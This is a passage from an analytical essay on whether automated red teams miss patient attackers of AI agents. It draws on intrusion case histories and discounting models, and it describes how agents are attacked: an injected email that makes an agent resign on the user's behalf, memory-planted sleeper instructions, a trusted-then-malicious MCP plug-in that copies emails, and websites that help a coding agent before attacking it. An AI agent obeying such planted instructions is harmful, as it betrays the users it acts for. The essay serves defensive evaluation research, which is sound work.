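# Do automated red teams miss patient attackers of AI agents?

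## What a patient attacker is, and the claim that tests miss it

Automated red teaming uses one AI system to find attacks on another. Companies that build AI agents rely on it to measure how well an agent resists manipulation and to generate training examples for the next version. The attackers in these exercises mostly work fast. They write an attack, soon learn whether it worked, and start again from scratch. Some human attackers instead spend months building up access or a good reputation before they use it. If automated red teams miss such attackers, an agent may look safer in its developer's tests than it is.

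### Agents and the tests that attack them

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions. A coding agent edits files and runs commands, for example, and a browser agent reads web pages, clicks and types. Agents have to read material that strangers wrote, such as emails, web pages and comments in code. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material, hoping that the agent will follow them instead of its user's. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, traces the problem to a long-known weakness in computer security, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data.

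According to *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on a red-teaming method, a growing view holds that developers can contain prompt injection but will probably never eliminate it. Developers therefore measure how hard it is to carry out. An automated red team searches for inputs, or sequences of actions, that make the agent under attack (the "defender") fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal within a set budget. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) defines this budget as a maximum number of strategies and a maximum number of conversational turns for each. The rate therefore depends on the attacker and its budget as well as on the agent. *AutoPI* cites twelve published defences, the majority of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, the rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve.

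*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published example of an automated red team. OpenAI trained the attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defenders that were learning to resist it. In a typical exercise, GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and one tool response (the text a tool returns to the agent). It rewrites that response, tries out drafts on the defender, and submits a final version. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train its model GPT-5.6, then used GPT-Red again to test it. In one exercise that OpenAI had kept out of training, the attack success rate was below 4%. Any kind of attack that GPT-Red misses would be missing from both the training data and the test score.

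### Some terms from reinforcement learning

GPT-Red learned through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) distinguishes attackers trained this way from search-based ones, which look for a working attack by generating and revising candidates. Terms from reinforcement learning are useful for describing both.

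Murphy (2024) defines the standard terms in *Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one complete attempt, after which the environment resets. The horizon is the point at which an episode ends. A red team can count its horizon in minutes or in attacker turns, where an attacker turn is one occasion on which the attacker chooses a new input. A defender step is a single action by the attacked agent, such as a tool call. One attacker turn can trigger many defender steps, and papers on AI security use "long-horizon" to mean many of either.

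The discount factor is a number from 0 to 1 that a reward is multiplied by for each step until it arrives. In Murphy's example, with a factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With a factor of 0, the system is "myopic" and pursues only its immediate reward. Murphy also interprets discounting as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which suits an intruder, who risks being discovered every day.

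A horizon and a discount factor both discourage waiting. The horizon makes any reward after the cut-off worthless but treats all earlier rewards alike, whereas the discount factor always favours sooner rewards. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this preference for sooner rewards "discounting bias" and notes that an objective with a fixed horizon and no discount factor avoids it. Removing the discount does not help an attacker whose campaign needs more turns than the episode contains.

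### Patience and its lookalikes

A patient attacker accepts a long delay, and losses along the way, in return for a larger or more likely reward. Patience involves a choice, so the attacker must have had something quicker to try or must have accepted a loss to take the slower option. If an attacker that cared only about its next reward would have acted the same way, the attack took no patience, even if it was slow.

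Computer security has a related notion, the advanced persistent threat. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *advanced persistent threat* describes a skilled, well-resourced adversary that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. It may also put itself in a position to do harm later. This definition combines patience with several other abilities. Tests of AI agents tend to isolate one ability at a time, and it is easy to mistake a test of something else for a test of patience.

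Retries are the simplest case. Language models give varying answers to the same input, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. When CAISI attempted each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so later attempts seem to have been about as likely to succeed as earlier ones.

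Persistence means keeping access or influence over time. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests it directly. An AI attacker starts with access to a machine and must install something that survives the loss of that access, but each attempt ends after 40 turns. An attacker can also persist through memory poisoning, which means planting false content in an agent's long-term memory so that it affects later sessions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies "sleeper" attacks of this type. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), the attacker plants an instruction in the first of four sessions, and the agent may act on it in the fourth, after two ordinary sessions. This can happen even though the experimenters wipe the conversation history between sessions. The attacker has nothing to do or pay for during the delay.

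Stealth means acting in ways that lower the chance of being noticed. Patient attackers usually need it because a longer campaign offers more chances for discovery, but quick attacks can need it too. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran required stealth within a single turn. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user a final answer that showed no sign of it.

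The last thing that can be mistaken for a patient attacker is an attack that takes the defending agent many steps to carry out. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas browser could steer the agent through harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The attack in *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) likewise follows a planned path of several steps, from the moment the agent meets the planted content to the final harm, and does not adapt during the run. In both cases, the attacker acts once and the agent takes all the steps that follow.

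### Three cases

Suppose first that an attacker makes a hundred independent tries in one hour. These are only retries, because each could succeed at once and the attacker gives up nothing by making it. They would still be only retries if spread over a hundred days, unless the attacker slowed down on purpose, for instance to stay below an alarm's threshold. The attacker would then be accepting a delay for a better chance of success, which is a modest form of patience.

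A planted email is harder to classify. In a demonstration that OpenAI published, an email in the user's inbox tells the agent to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. Nothing happens until the user asks for help with an out-of-office reply. The agent then finds the email and resigns on the user's behalf. The email might sit there for a minute or a month, but the delay doesn't make the attacker patient, because the attacker makes no further decisions and gives up nothing in that time. Even a very impatient attacker would send the email if it had nothing quicker to try. An attacker would be patient if it had a working attack and held it back until the agent was handling a large payment.

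A clear example of a patient attacker is a contributor who does two years of honest work for a software project, earns the right to approve changes, and then abuses it. This is roughly what happened with the backdoor discovered in 2024 in the compression tool XZ Utils. The contributor could have submitted a malicious change in the first week. The honest work took a lot of effort, but it made the attack more likely to succeed and increased what the attacker could gain.

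*The Long Con on the Web* (2026) contains a small-scale version of a patient attack on AI agents, in which a fraudulent website gives a coding agent correct help before attacking it. Across the same 56 scenarios, the attack succeeded against OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 25.0% of cases without prior help and in 85.7% after five helpful exchanges. Five exchanges take far less time than two years, but the attacker still puts in effort first and benefits later, which suggests that a test of patience need not run for two years. The test would have to preserve the early effort, the later benefit, and the hazard in between, which is the chance at each step that the defender discovers a still-undetected attacker. Where the delay itself helps the attacker, as when a project's maintainers slowly come to trust a newcomer, the test has to simulate that too.

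### The claim in five premises

Several papers already make part of this complaint. *Bad Memory* (2026) reviews earlier research on prompt injection and objects that all of it treats an attack as succeeding or failing within one task. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) finds that the main benchmarks mostly stay within a single session, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that a benchmark cannot observe memory poisoning if it resets the agent's context between tasks. These objections concern how long the tests run and how much the agent remembers. The claim about patience also concerns the attacker's incentives. A test can run for many sessions and let the agent keep its memory, yet still give the attacker nothing to gain by waiting.

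The full argument runs as follows:

1. Some capable attackers wait, and gain by it.
2. The objectives and limits of automated attackers make waiting worthless to them.
3. Where waiting would pay, training seldom finds it.
4. Slow attacks expose failures in agents that fast attacks miss.
5. Nothing else in the tests makes up for the gap.

It would follow that an agent's measured robustness overstates its robustness to patient attackers, though the measurement could still be accurate for fast ones. Only one of premises 2 and 3 has to hold for a given red team, because its attacker will miss slow campaigns if it has no reason to wait, or if it has a reason but never learns to. If premise 1 is false, the conclusion might still be true, but it would matter little in practice.

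Records of real intrusions are the natural way to test whether attackers gain by waiting. The premise would fail if long campaigns achieved no more than quick ones, or if they were long only by accident. Dwell time, a common statistic, measures the time between an intruder's first access and its detection. It can mislead here, since it may be long simply because nobody was looking. A long dwell time shows persistence, but it shows patience only if the intruder put off something it could have done earlier.

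Whether the premise about objectives and limits is true depends on how developers configure their attackers. Wallace and colleagues report that in GPT-Red's prompt-injection exercises, only the final attack earns a reward and OpenAI discards the trial queries, so in the basic set-up the attacker has no later turn to save anything for. Some of GPT-Red's other exercises allow several turns, although it has trained less on those. Evidence against the premise would be a set of red teams in use whose horizons are long enough for a campaign and whose discounting, if any, leaves the delayed payoff worth more than the quick one.

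Whether training would then find the slow campaign depends on exploration (trying actions of unknown value in the hope of finding better strategies) and credit assignment (working out which earlier actions caused a later reward). Both should get harder as the reward moves further away. The premise would fail if an attacker, given no hints, reliably came to prefer a delayed attack in an environment where that attack earns more reward. This is plausible because GPT-Red started out as GPT-5.5, and a capable language model has presumably been trained on text about confidence tricks, so it doesn't have to discover the idea by chance.

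To show that slow attacks expose additional failures, an experiment has to compare them with fast attacks of equal effort and skill. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes part of this comparison. Against an agent running GPT-5.1, a single injected message succeeded in about 2% of cases, and an attack spread over up to five turns succeeded in 21.5%. Against an agent running Claude 4.5, both failed every time. However, the single message followed a fixed template while the longer attack adapted to the agent's responses, so the comparison can't separate the effect of slowness from that of skill. In *AgentCanary* (2026), attacks that unfold over several sessions in harmless-looking steps were the second most effective type in the benchmark. The premise that slow attacks expose additional failures would be wrong if agents that withstood well-resourced fast attacks regularly withstood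 slow ones too.

The remaining premise is that nothing else in the testing makes up for automated attackers' haste. Their advantages over outsiders could do so. OpenAI, for example, lets its Atlas attacker read the defender's private reasoning. Human red teams may also catch what automated ones miss. If agents hardened against fast, privileged attackers also resisted slow attackers without those privileges, the gap would be harmless. But testing with privileged attackers does not automatically give that protection. Participants in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, which is more than most real attackers know. However, attacker and agent each had only one turn, so the researchers describe their results as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. The results leave open what an attacker could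 do with more turns.

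## How patient human attackers have worked

Investigators have reconstructed a few long intrusions in enough detail to date the attacker's moves. These cases let us test whether some capable attackers wait and benefit from waiting. A long intrusion shows patience only if the attacker passed up a quicker option, and by that standard some of the longest cases are weaker evidence than they first appear.

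### Access held in reserve

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, though China denies involvement. The main public account of the group is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) issued with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries. The group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of their networks for at least five years.

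Once the group held valid accounts, it did very little except study the network and return from time to time to refresh its stolen credentials. In one organisation it probably copied the password database from three login servers over four years. In another it took the database twice in nine months. Passwords change, so an intruder has to keep stealing them to keep its access.

CISA and its partners assess with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical equipment in a future crisis or war, because its targets and behaviour do not fit ordinary spying. The group was also patient in the strict sense, since it held off when it could have attempted damage. In some networks it could already reach the systems that run such equipment, and in one confirmed case it had entered one control system and could have moved on to a second.

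Waiting let the group choose when to act. Cutting off a town's water in an ordinary week would expose the group for little gain, whereas doing so during a military mobilisation might justify the years spent maintaining access. This reasoning depends on the agencies' interpretation of the group's intentions, however, and the group has not yet gained the advantage they expect.

Attackers who hold access in reserve also risk discovery every day. ITPro's *300 days under the radar* describes how a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, found intruders from an overlapping group in November 2023 while installing new security tools. The intruders had probably been in the network since February, and investigators put their stay at more than 300 days.

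### Learning the target before striking

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program with which companies and governments monitor their computer networks. In 2020 attackers hid a backdoor called SUNBURST in Orion's updates, so that customers installed it themselves. The apparent start of the campaign moved back as the investigation went on. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. By May 2021 SolarWinds had evidence that the attacker had been inside for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019. Together the accounts give this timeline:

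- January 2019 or earlier: the attacker is inside SolarWinds, watching its email and its software development systems.
- 12 September 2019: the attacker makes its first known test, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The October release of Orion then carries changes that test whether inserted code will go through.
- 20 February 2020: the attacker starts inserting SUNBURST itself.
- March to June 2020: SolarWinds releases the infected versions to customers.
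- June 2020: the attacker removes its code from SolarWinds' systems.
- 12 December 2020: SolarWinds learns of the attack.

The attacker used the early months to learn about SolarWinds. It altered the software during the automated process that assembles it and left the stored source code unchanged, so a programmer reading that code would have seen nothing wrong. Someone in a hurry could have settled for stealing from SolarWinds directly. This attacker did copy files that probably held source code, but it kept working towards a larger reward.

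Part of the gap of several months between the test and the real insertion may have been engineering work, because the final attack used an updated version of the insertion tool. The backdoor's behaviour is clearer evidence of deliberate delay. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the first public analysis, found that SUNBURST lay dormant for 12 to 14 days after it arrived on a machine. The attacker gave up about two weeks of access to every victim, presumably so that nobody would connect strange network traffic with a recent update.

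The attacker was also selective. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an infected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attacker hacked fewer than 100 of them. Many of the others were out of reach because they never installed the update or because they installed it on a server without internet access. Hacking more of the reachable customers would have raised the chance of exposure. SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that may have been early signs of the attack. It had investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security firms, but they didn't find the cause.

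SolarWinds gives the best evidence of all these campaigns that waiting helped the attacker. FireEye found victims in government, consulting, technology and telecommunications on several continents, and CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* credits the attacker with "patience, operational security, and complex tradecraft".

### Trust earned in public

Anyone could contribute to XZ Utils, so the attackers did not need to break in, but they did need permission to add code that nobody else would check. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the 29-month campaign from 29 October 2021, when a contributor called Jia Tan appeared, to its public disclosure on 29 March 2024.

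The project depended on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. According to Ars Technica's account, relayed in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), Jia Tan submitted a patch in 2022, and almost at once a newcomer to the project's mailing list complained that Collin was updating the software too slowly. Several other people new to the list added to the pressure. Jia Tan eventually became co-maintainer, which, according to The Intercept (2024), allowed Tan to add code without anyone's approval.

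If the complainers were working with Jia Tan, as seems likely, the attackers were willing to spend years but tried to shorten the wait. They may also have tried a quicker attack at the same time. In 2021 the same account replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and nobody noticed. If the attackers meant to weaken libarchive, not all of their early contributions were honest.

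Disclosure ended the XZ Utils campaign and destroyed any value the attacker's position still had. The case is therefore stronger evidence that attackers choose to wait than that waiting works.

A smaller attack of the same type has affected AI agents. The postmark-mcp package was a plug-in that impersonated the email company Postmark and let agents send email through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Koi, the security firm that exposed it, found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the attacker. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and reports more than 1,643 downloads of the package before its removal. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a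 public vulnerability database, listed the package as malicious nine days after version 1.0.16 was released.

Postmark says the impostor "built trust over 15 versions". That may well be right, but the number of versions doesn't show how long this took, since a developer can publish fifteen in a week. The impostor could also have started honestly and turned dishonest late. Either way, the attack took far less effort than Jia Tan's. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* reports that the attacker copied the working code from Postmark's public repository, so Postmark had done most of the legitimate work.

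People began using the package routinely while it was still clean. Koi describes agents calling such tools hundreds of times a day with no review of what they do. The attack did not depend on persuading the language model, because a person had already installed the package. Anyone who updated to the new version gave the attacker a copy of whatever their agent sent. A test that attacks only the model's judgement would miss this route, however many turns it allowed.

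### A fast break-in and a long stay

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese spies have planted in law firms, technology companies and government bodies. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders stayed undetected for an average of 393 days. They favoured network appliances and the servers that manage virtual machines, where the usual security software does not run.

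A figure like 393 days need not mean that intruders moved slowly, because in the one intrusion with published daily dates they moved quickly and then stayed for months. According to CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), the intruders used a compromised web server on 11 April 2024 and copied a password database the same day. On 12 April they copied a second one from the internal network and used it to reach the server that manages the organisation's virtual machines, where they installed the backdoor. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later. Nothing in those first two days suggests that they were holding back, but CISA could not establish how or when they had first compromised the web server, so they may have moved more slowly before then.

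The long stay that followed mostly shows persistence. Yoder and colleagues found that the intruders wanted the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and people whose work mattered to Chinese economic or espionage interests. A spy with access to a mailbox gets new email every day, so even one who cared only about the coming week would have reason to stay.

One BRICKSTORM sample does show patience. The attackers installed it after the victim had begun to investigate them, with a timer that kept it silent until a set date months ahead. They gave up months of use from that copy to improve its chance of surviving the clean-up. This is a single sample, but it shows an attacker changing pace in response to the defender's actions, which a fixed script for a "slow attack" would not reproduce.

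### How common long intrusions are

Most intrusions that investigators see are short. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. It was nine days when victims found the intrusion themselves and 25 when an outsider told them. The median has fallen from 146 days in 2015, according to Fixed Intel, a news aggregator.

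The attacker's motive makes a much larger difference. Espionage cases had a median dwell time of 122 days, as did cases of North Korean IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false pretences. Ransomware attackers, by contrast, have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and in 44% of ransomware cases the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. Dwell time in those cases depends on when the attacker chose to act and has little to do with the defender's skill at detection. The overall median can therefore fall because extortion makes up a larger share of cases, as well as because defence improves.

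A median also barely reflects the longest cases. In an invented set of 100 intrusions, 85 last ten days and 15 last 400. The median is ten days, and it would still be ten if the 15 long ones lasted ten years. Those 15 account for about 88% of all the days that intruders spent inside. The average is 68.5 days, which is not typical of either group. Because a few very long intrusions can raise an average without moving a median, the 393-day average for BRICKSTORM and the 122-day median for espionage are not directly comparable.

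Not all human attackers are patient. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes criminals as optimising for immediate impact and spies for persistence. Often one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the extortion. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Financially motivated groups made up 41% of the activity clusters Mandiant tracked in 2025, and espionage groups made up 16%. If most attackers of AI agents want quick money, a fast automated red team resembles them fairly well, and patient attackers are a smaller part of the risk, though possibly a more damaging one.

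An operation can also combine speed and patience. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* reports on a group that the industrial security firm Dragos calls SYLVANITE. SYLVANITE breaks into utilities and passes the access to Volt Typhoon, which then stays inside. A test that ends at the break-in would cover only SYLVANITE's part of the operation.

### What the record leaves out

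These cases are famous because they are unusual, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often patient attacks happen. Mandiant's figures are broader but cover only intrusions that someone discovered and called Mandiant in to investigate. Both exclude undiscovered campaigns, and long, careful campaigns are the most likely to go undiscovered. Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that Volt Typhoon has compromised sites that "we will never find". US officials say that any count of its victims is probably too low.

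Recorded dwell times are often minimums because evidence of a campaign's early stages has been lost. Many organisations keep their logs for 90 days. In many BRICKSTORM cases, the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim's logs covered, so investigators could not see how they had got in. SolarWinds dated the start of its intrusion at least eight months earlier in a later report than in a previous one.

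The record is also biased in the other direction. An intruder who plans to wait a year but loses access in the second week appears in the statistics as a fast attacker who failed, and such failures seldom become case studies. The record therefore overstates how well patience works and may understate how many attackers try it. It also lacks the data to compare similar attackers who did and did not wait, so it cannot show whether waiting helps attackers on average.

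SolarWinds is enough to establish the premise without such a comparison, because the premise concerns only *some* capable attackers. Volt Typhoon is an example of an attacker that holds back when it could already attempt harm, though its gain from waiting is still hypothetical. How often waiting is the better choice depends on the size of the later reward and the risk of being discovered before then. Models of discounting can make this relationship precise.

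### Whether AI changes the pace

Better AI could make attackers faster, more patient or both, but the evidence from 2025 mostly concerns speed. Kutscher writes that attackers are using AI to work faster, and Mandiant found the gains mainly in early work such as reconnaissance, writing deceptive messages and developing malware. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches, and traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures.

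In one of Mandiant's cases, a credential-stealing program called QUIETVAULT looked for AI command-line tools on the machines it infected and prompted them to help find access tokens for software repositories. The theft was quick and didn't require building trust or waiting. Other malware queries a language model while it runs to evade detection, which would help a long campaign at least as much as a short one.

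Attackers may also become more patient if AI can do the work that waiting requires. Volt Typhoon continually works to keep its access and follow changes in each network, and Jia Tan's position took years of contributions. If AI can do that upkeep with little human labour, an attacker could hold many more targets in reserve. The same tools may help defenders search old logs and find intruders sooner, which would make waiting riskier. It is not possible to separate these effects in Mandiant's 2025 figures. Median dwell time rose by three days, which Mandiant attributes to the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases.

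### What an AI agent offers a patient attacker

Each of these campaigns depended on something that lasted at the target, such as a password that kept working or a maintainer who remembered months of good patches. An agent that starts every task with no memory, and whose access expires when the task ends, gives an attacker little to build on, but many agents keep memory or access for longer. Kutscher reports that attackers already collect long-lived access tokens for online services, and agents commonly hold such tokens. Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman told ITPro that MCP plug-ins run with the same privileges as the assistant but don't appear in any inventory of a company's systems.

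The analogy to AI agents is weakest for personal trust. A human maintainer relaxes after a contributor has done two years of good work. An agent can do something similar only if it remembers the contributor or reads their history, although *The Long Con on the Web* found a comparable effect after just five helpful exchanges. Content planted in an agent's long-term memory could play the role of a hidden backdoor, but experiments are needed to show whether such slow attacks succeed where fast ones fail.

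| Case | What the waiting bought | What the target had to provide | Whether an AI agent offers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | A choice of moment | Stored credentials that the attacker could keep refreshing for years | Yes, if the agent holds long-lived tokens or passwords; hardly, if access expires after each task |
| SolarWinds | Knowledge of how the company built its software, then access to its customers | An update channel that customers trusted | Yes, through updates to plug-ins and to the agent's own software |
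| XZ Utils | Permission to add code without approval | A maintainer who remembered past work and came to trust its author | Partly; the agent needs a memory of the contributor or access to a record of past work |
| BRICKSTORM | More material to steal and, in one sample, a better chance of surviving the clean-up | Unmonitored machines on which planted code survived a restart | Partly; long-term memory can preserve planted content, and plug-ins may escape monitoring |
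| postmark-mcp | A place in users' routines | Users who trusted the package and agents that ran it without review | Yes; the package was built for agents |

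## How discounting decides between a fast exploit and a slow campaign

An automated attacker will wait, as some human attackers do, only if a slow attack scores higher than a fast one under its objective. That depends on the discount factor and time limit its developers choose, how much larger the slow attack's reward is before discounting, and how likely the defender is to notice the attacker in the meantime.

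### One fast attack and one slow one

A reinforcement-learning system tries to maximise its return, the sum of its discounted future rewards:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ·rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Suppose an attacker can choose between two attacks that are equally likely to succeed. The fast one gives a reward of 1 at step 5, and the slow one gives a reward of 10 at step 200. Their discounted values are γ⁵ and 10·γ²⁰⁰, so the slow attack is worth 10·γ¹⁹⁵ times as much as the fast one.

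The two attacks are worth the same when the discount factor γ is about 0.988. At 0.99 the slow attack is worth about 1.4 times as much as the fast one, and at 0.95 it is worth less than a thousandth as much. To match the fast attack at 0.95, the slow attack would need a reward of about 22,000 instead of 10. Raising its reward from 10 to 100 lowers the break-even γ only from 0.988 to 0.977, because the discount compounds over the whole delay.

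A common rule of thumb is that rewards more than about 1/(1−γ) steps away count for little. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) calls this number the planning horizon. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 20 steps at 0.95. The rule is rough, since at 0.99 a reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value. In the example, the slow payoff arrives at twice the planning horizon but is still worth more than the fast one after discounting, because it is ten times as large.

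If every episode ends at step 100, a slow attack that would succeed only after that earns no reward, whatever the discount factor γ. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that a fixed limit makes it safe to set γ to 1, because the sum of rewards can no longer grow without bound. Many developers keep γ below 1 anyway to favour short-term rewards, so their systems have both a time limit and a discount.

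The discount applies to steps, and a step can stand for any length of time, so we can infer little about an attacker's patience from its discount factor unless we know what a step represents. If a simulated attacker can skip a month with one action, the payoff is discounted for only one step. If it has to choose to wait every hour, the same month takes 720 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the payoff shrinks to less than a thousandth of its value.

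The example also assumes that the attacker gets only one attack. If it could repeat the fast attack every five steps, it would collect 40 by step 200, four times the slow payoff, and would prefer the fast attack even without discounting. Waiting makes sense only if a fast attack makes later attacks harder, for instance by alerting the defender.

### Detection acts like a discount

Suppose an attacker has the same probability h of being discovered at each step, and discovery ends the attack with nothing gained. The probability of remaining undiscovered after t steps is (1−h)ᵗ, so the expected discounted value of a reward r at step t is γᵗ·(1−h)ᵗ·r, or [γ(1−h)]ᵗ·r. The risk of discovery therefore has the same effect on the reward's value as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−h).

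With a hazard of 0.5% per step and γ = 0.99, the effective discount factor is about 0.985, which is below the break-even point. The slow attack is now worth only 0.53 times as much as the fast one, so the attacker should switch.

| Discount factor | Hazard per step | Time limit | Value of the slow attack (fast attack = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5% | None | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | None | 1.4 |
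| 0.99 | 0.5% | None | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0 | None | 0.0005 |
| Any | Any | 100 steps | 0 |

Real attackers who run a high risk of discovery can therefore rationally prefer quick rewards, and an automated attacker that does the same imitates them correctly. A test is biased only if its effective discount differs from that of the attackers it is supposed to represent. It can also be biased towards too much patience, since a red team with no discount and no simulated detection would favour long campaigns that a real intruder would abandon as too dangerous.

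A developer can introduce a bias by accident by counting the same risk twice. Suppose a real attacker doesn't mind delay but faces a hazard of 0.5% per step. For this attacker, the slow attack is worth 3.8 times as much as the fast one. If the developer simulates that hazard faithfully but also keeps a common discount factor of 0.99, the automated attacker would choose the fast attack, even though the real attacker would choose the slow one.

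A single discount factor represents the risk of detection exactly only if the hazard is constant. Real hazards change, partly because attackers lower them by lying dormant, as SUNBURST did, or by earning trust. Suppose the hazard is 2% per step for the first 20 steps and 0.1% per step after that. At the start, the attacker has a 56% chance of lasting 200 steps. Once it has survived the first 20, its chance of lasting the other 180 is 84%, so it should become more patient as it goes on, which a single discount factor can't capture.

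### When to use an attack that may work only once

In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) model an attacker that already has a way into a target's computers and has to decide when to use it. They call this means of entry a "resource" and describe it with two probabilities. Stealth is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker uses it now, and Persistence is the chance that it will still work if the attacker leaves it unused. Both terms are capitalized here because they are narrower than the ordinary security words.

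Each year brings new stakes, which might be high in a war and low in a quiet year. The attacker knows this year's stakes and how often each level occurs, but not when a high-stakes year will come. Its policy is a Threshold, the lowest stakes at which it will use the resource. The value V of holding the resource is then:

V = p·(G + w·S·V) + (1−p)·w·P·V

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the Threshold in a given year, and G is the average gain when they do. S is Stealth, P is Persistence and w is the yearly discount factor, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9. The product w·P plays the same role as γ(1−h) above, because Persistence is the chance that an unused resource survives.

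In the model's example, a die roll sets the stakes, so they are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is 10%, the attacker should use the resource at once, however low the stakes. If it is 100%, the attacker should wait for a 4 or higher. Stealth has the opposite effect, because an attacker has less reason to save a resource that is likely to survive being used. With Persistence fixed at 80%, raising Stealth from 10% to 80% lowers the best Threshold from 3 to 1.

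Rare, very large stakes also favour waiting. If the die's six faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with 100% Persistence and 50% Stealth should wait for one of the top two. With the ordinary die, it should accept any of the top three. When the stakes never change, the attacker should start using the resource as soon as possible and continue for as long as possible. Axelrod and Iliev's example is criminals who profit from stolen credit card details. This fits Mandiant's finding that criminals tend to act quickly and spies tend to stay.

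Axelrod and Iliev's case histories are weaker support than the mathematics. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on four previously unknown software flaws. Axelrod and Iliev infer that its Persistence was low and that its makers were right to use it early. But they estimate the stakes and probabilities from accounts written afterward, so the case illustrates the model more than it tests it. They also judge that China acted too soon in 2010 by cutting off exports of rare-earth materials during a dispute with Japan. The cut-off led importing countries to invest in other sources, which weakened the threat of another one. If that is right, even states can be less patient than they should be, and a test that imitates the best possible attacker may simulate more patience than real attackers have.

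The model also shows roughly how far ordinary discount factors are from a state's. A yearly factor of 0.9 equals about 0.9997 per day. If a red team's steps represent days and γ is 0.99, a reward one year away keeps 2.6% of its value. A state with Axelrod and Iliev's discount and a resource with 80% Persistence would still value that reward at 72% of its full value.

Axelrod and Iliev's model fits Volt Typhoon's reserve of access better than the XZ Utils campaign, because it assumes an attacker that already has its resource and cannot influence the stakes. Jia Tan and the fraudulent website in *The Long Con on the Web* first had to create their resource by being helpful. The model leaves out such cases, where the current stakes depend on earlier events.

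AI agents fit the model imperfectly in other ways. One agent may serve millions of users, so an attacker who can find a user making a large payment today doesn't need to wait for a high-stakes year. But an attack on one user may prompt the developer to protect all of them. That makes Stealth low and gives the attacker a reason to save a good attack for a valuable target.

Automated red teaming should affect when attackers act. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the more people search for software flaws, the sooner someone else will find any given flaw. This lowers Persistence and gives attackers a reason to use the flaws they know about quickly. Automated red teams also search for flaws, and developers train new models on the results. An attacker that relies on a trick against one version of a model therefore has reason to act quickly, while one that relies on a good reputation or on content in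 an agent's memory has less to fear from a new version, provided the reputation or memory carries over.

### Fighting over control

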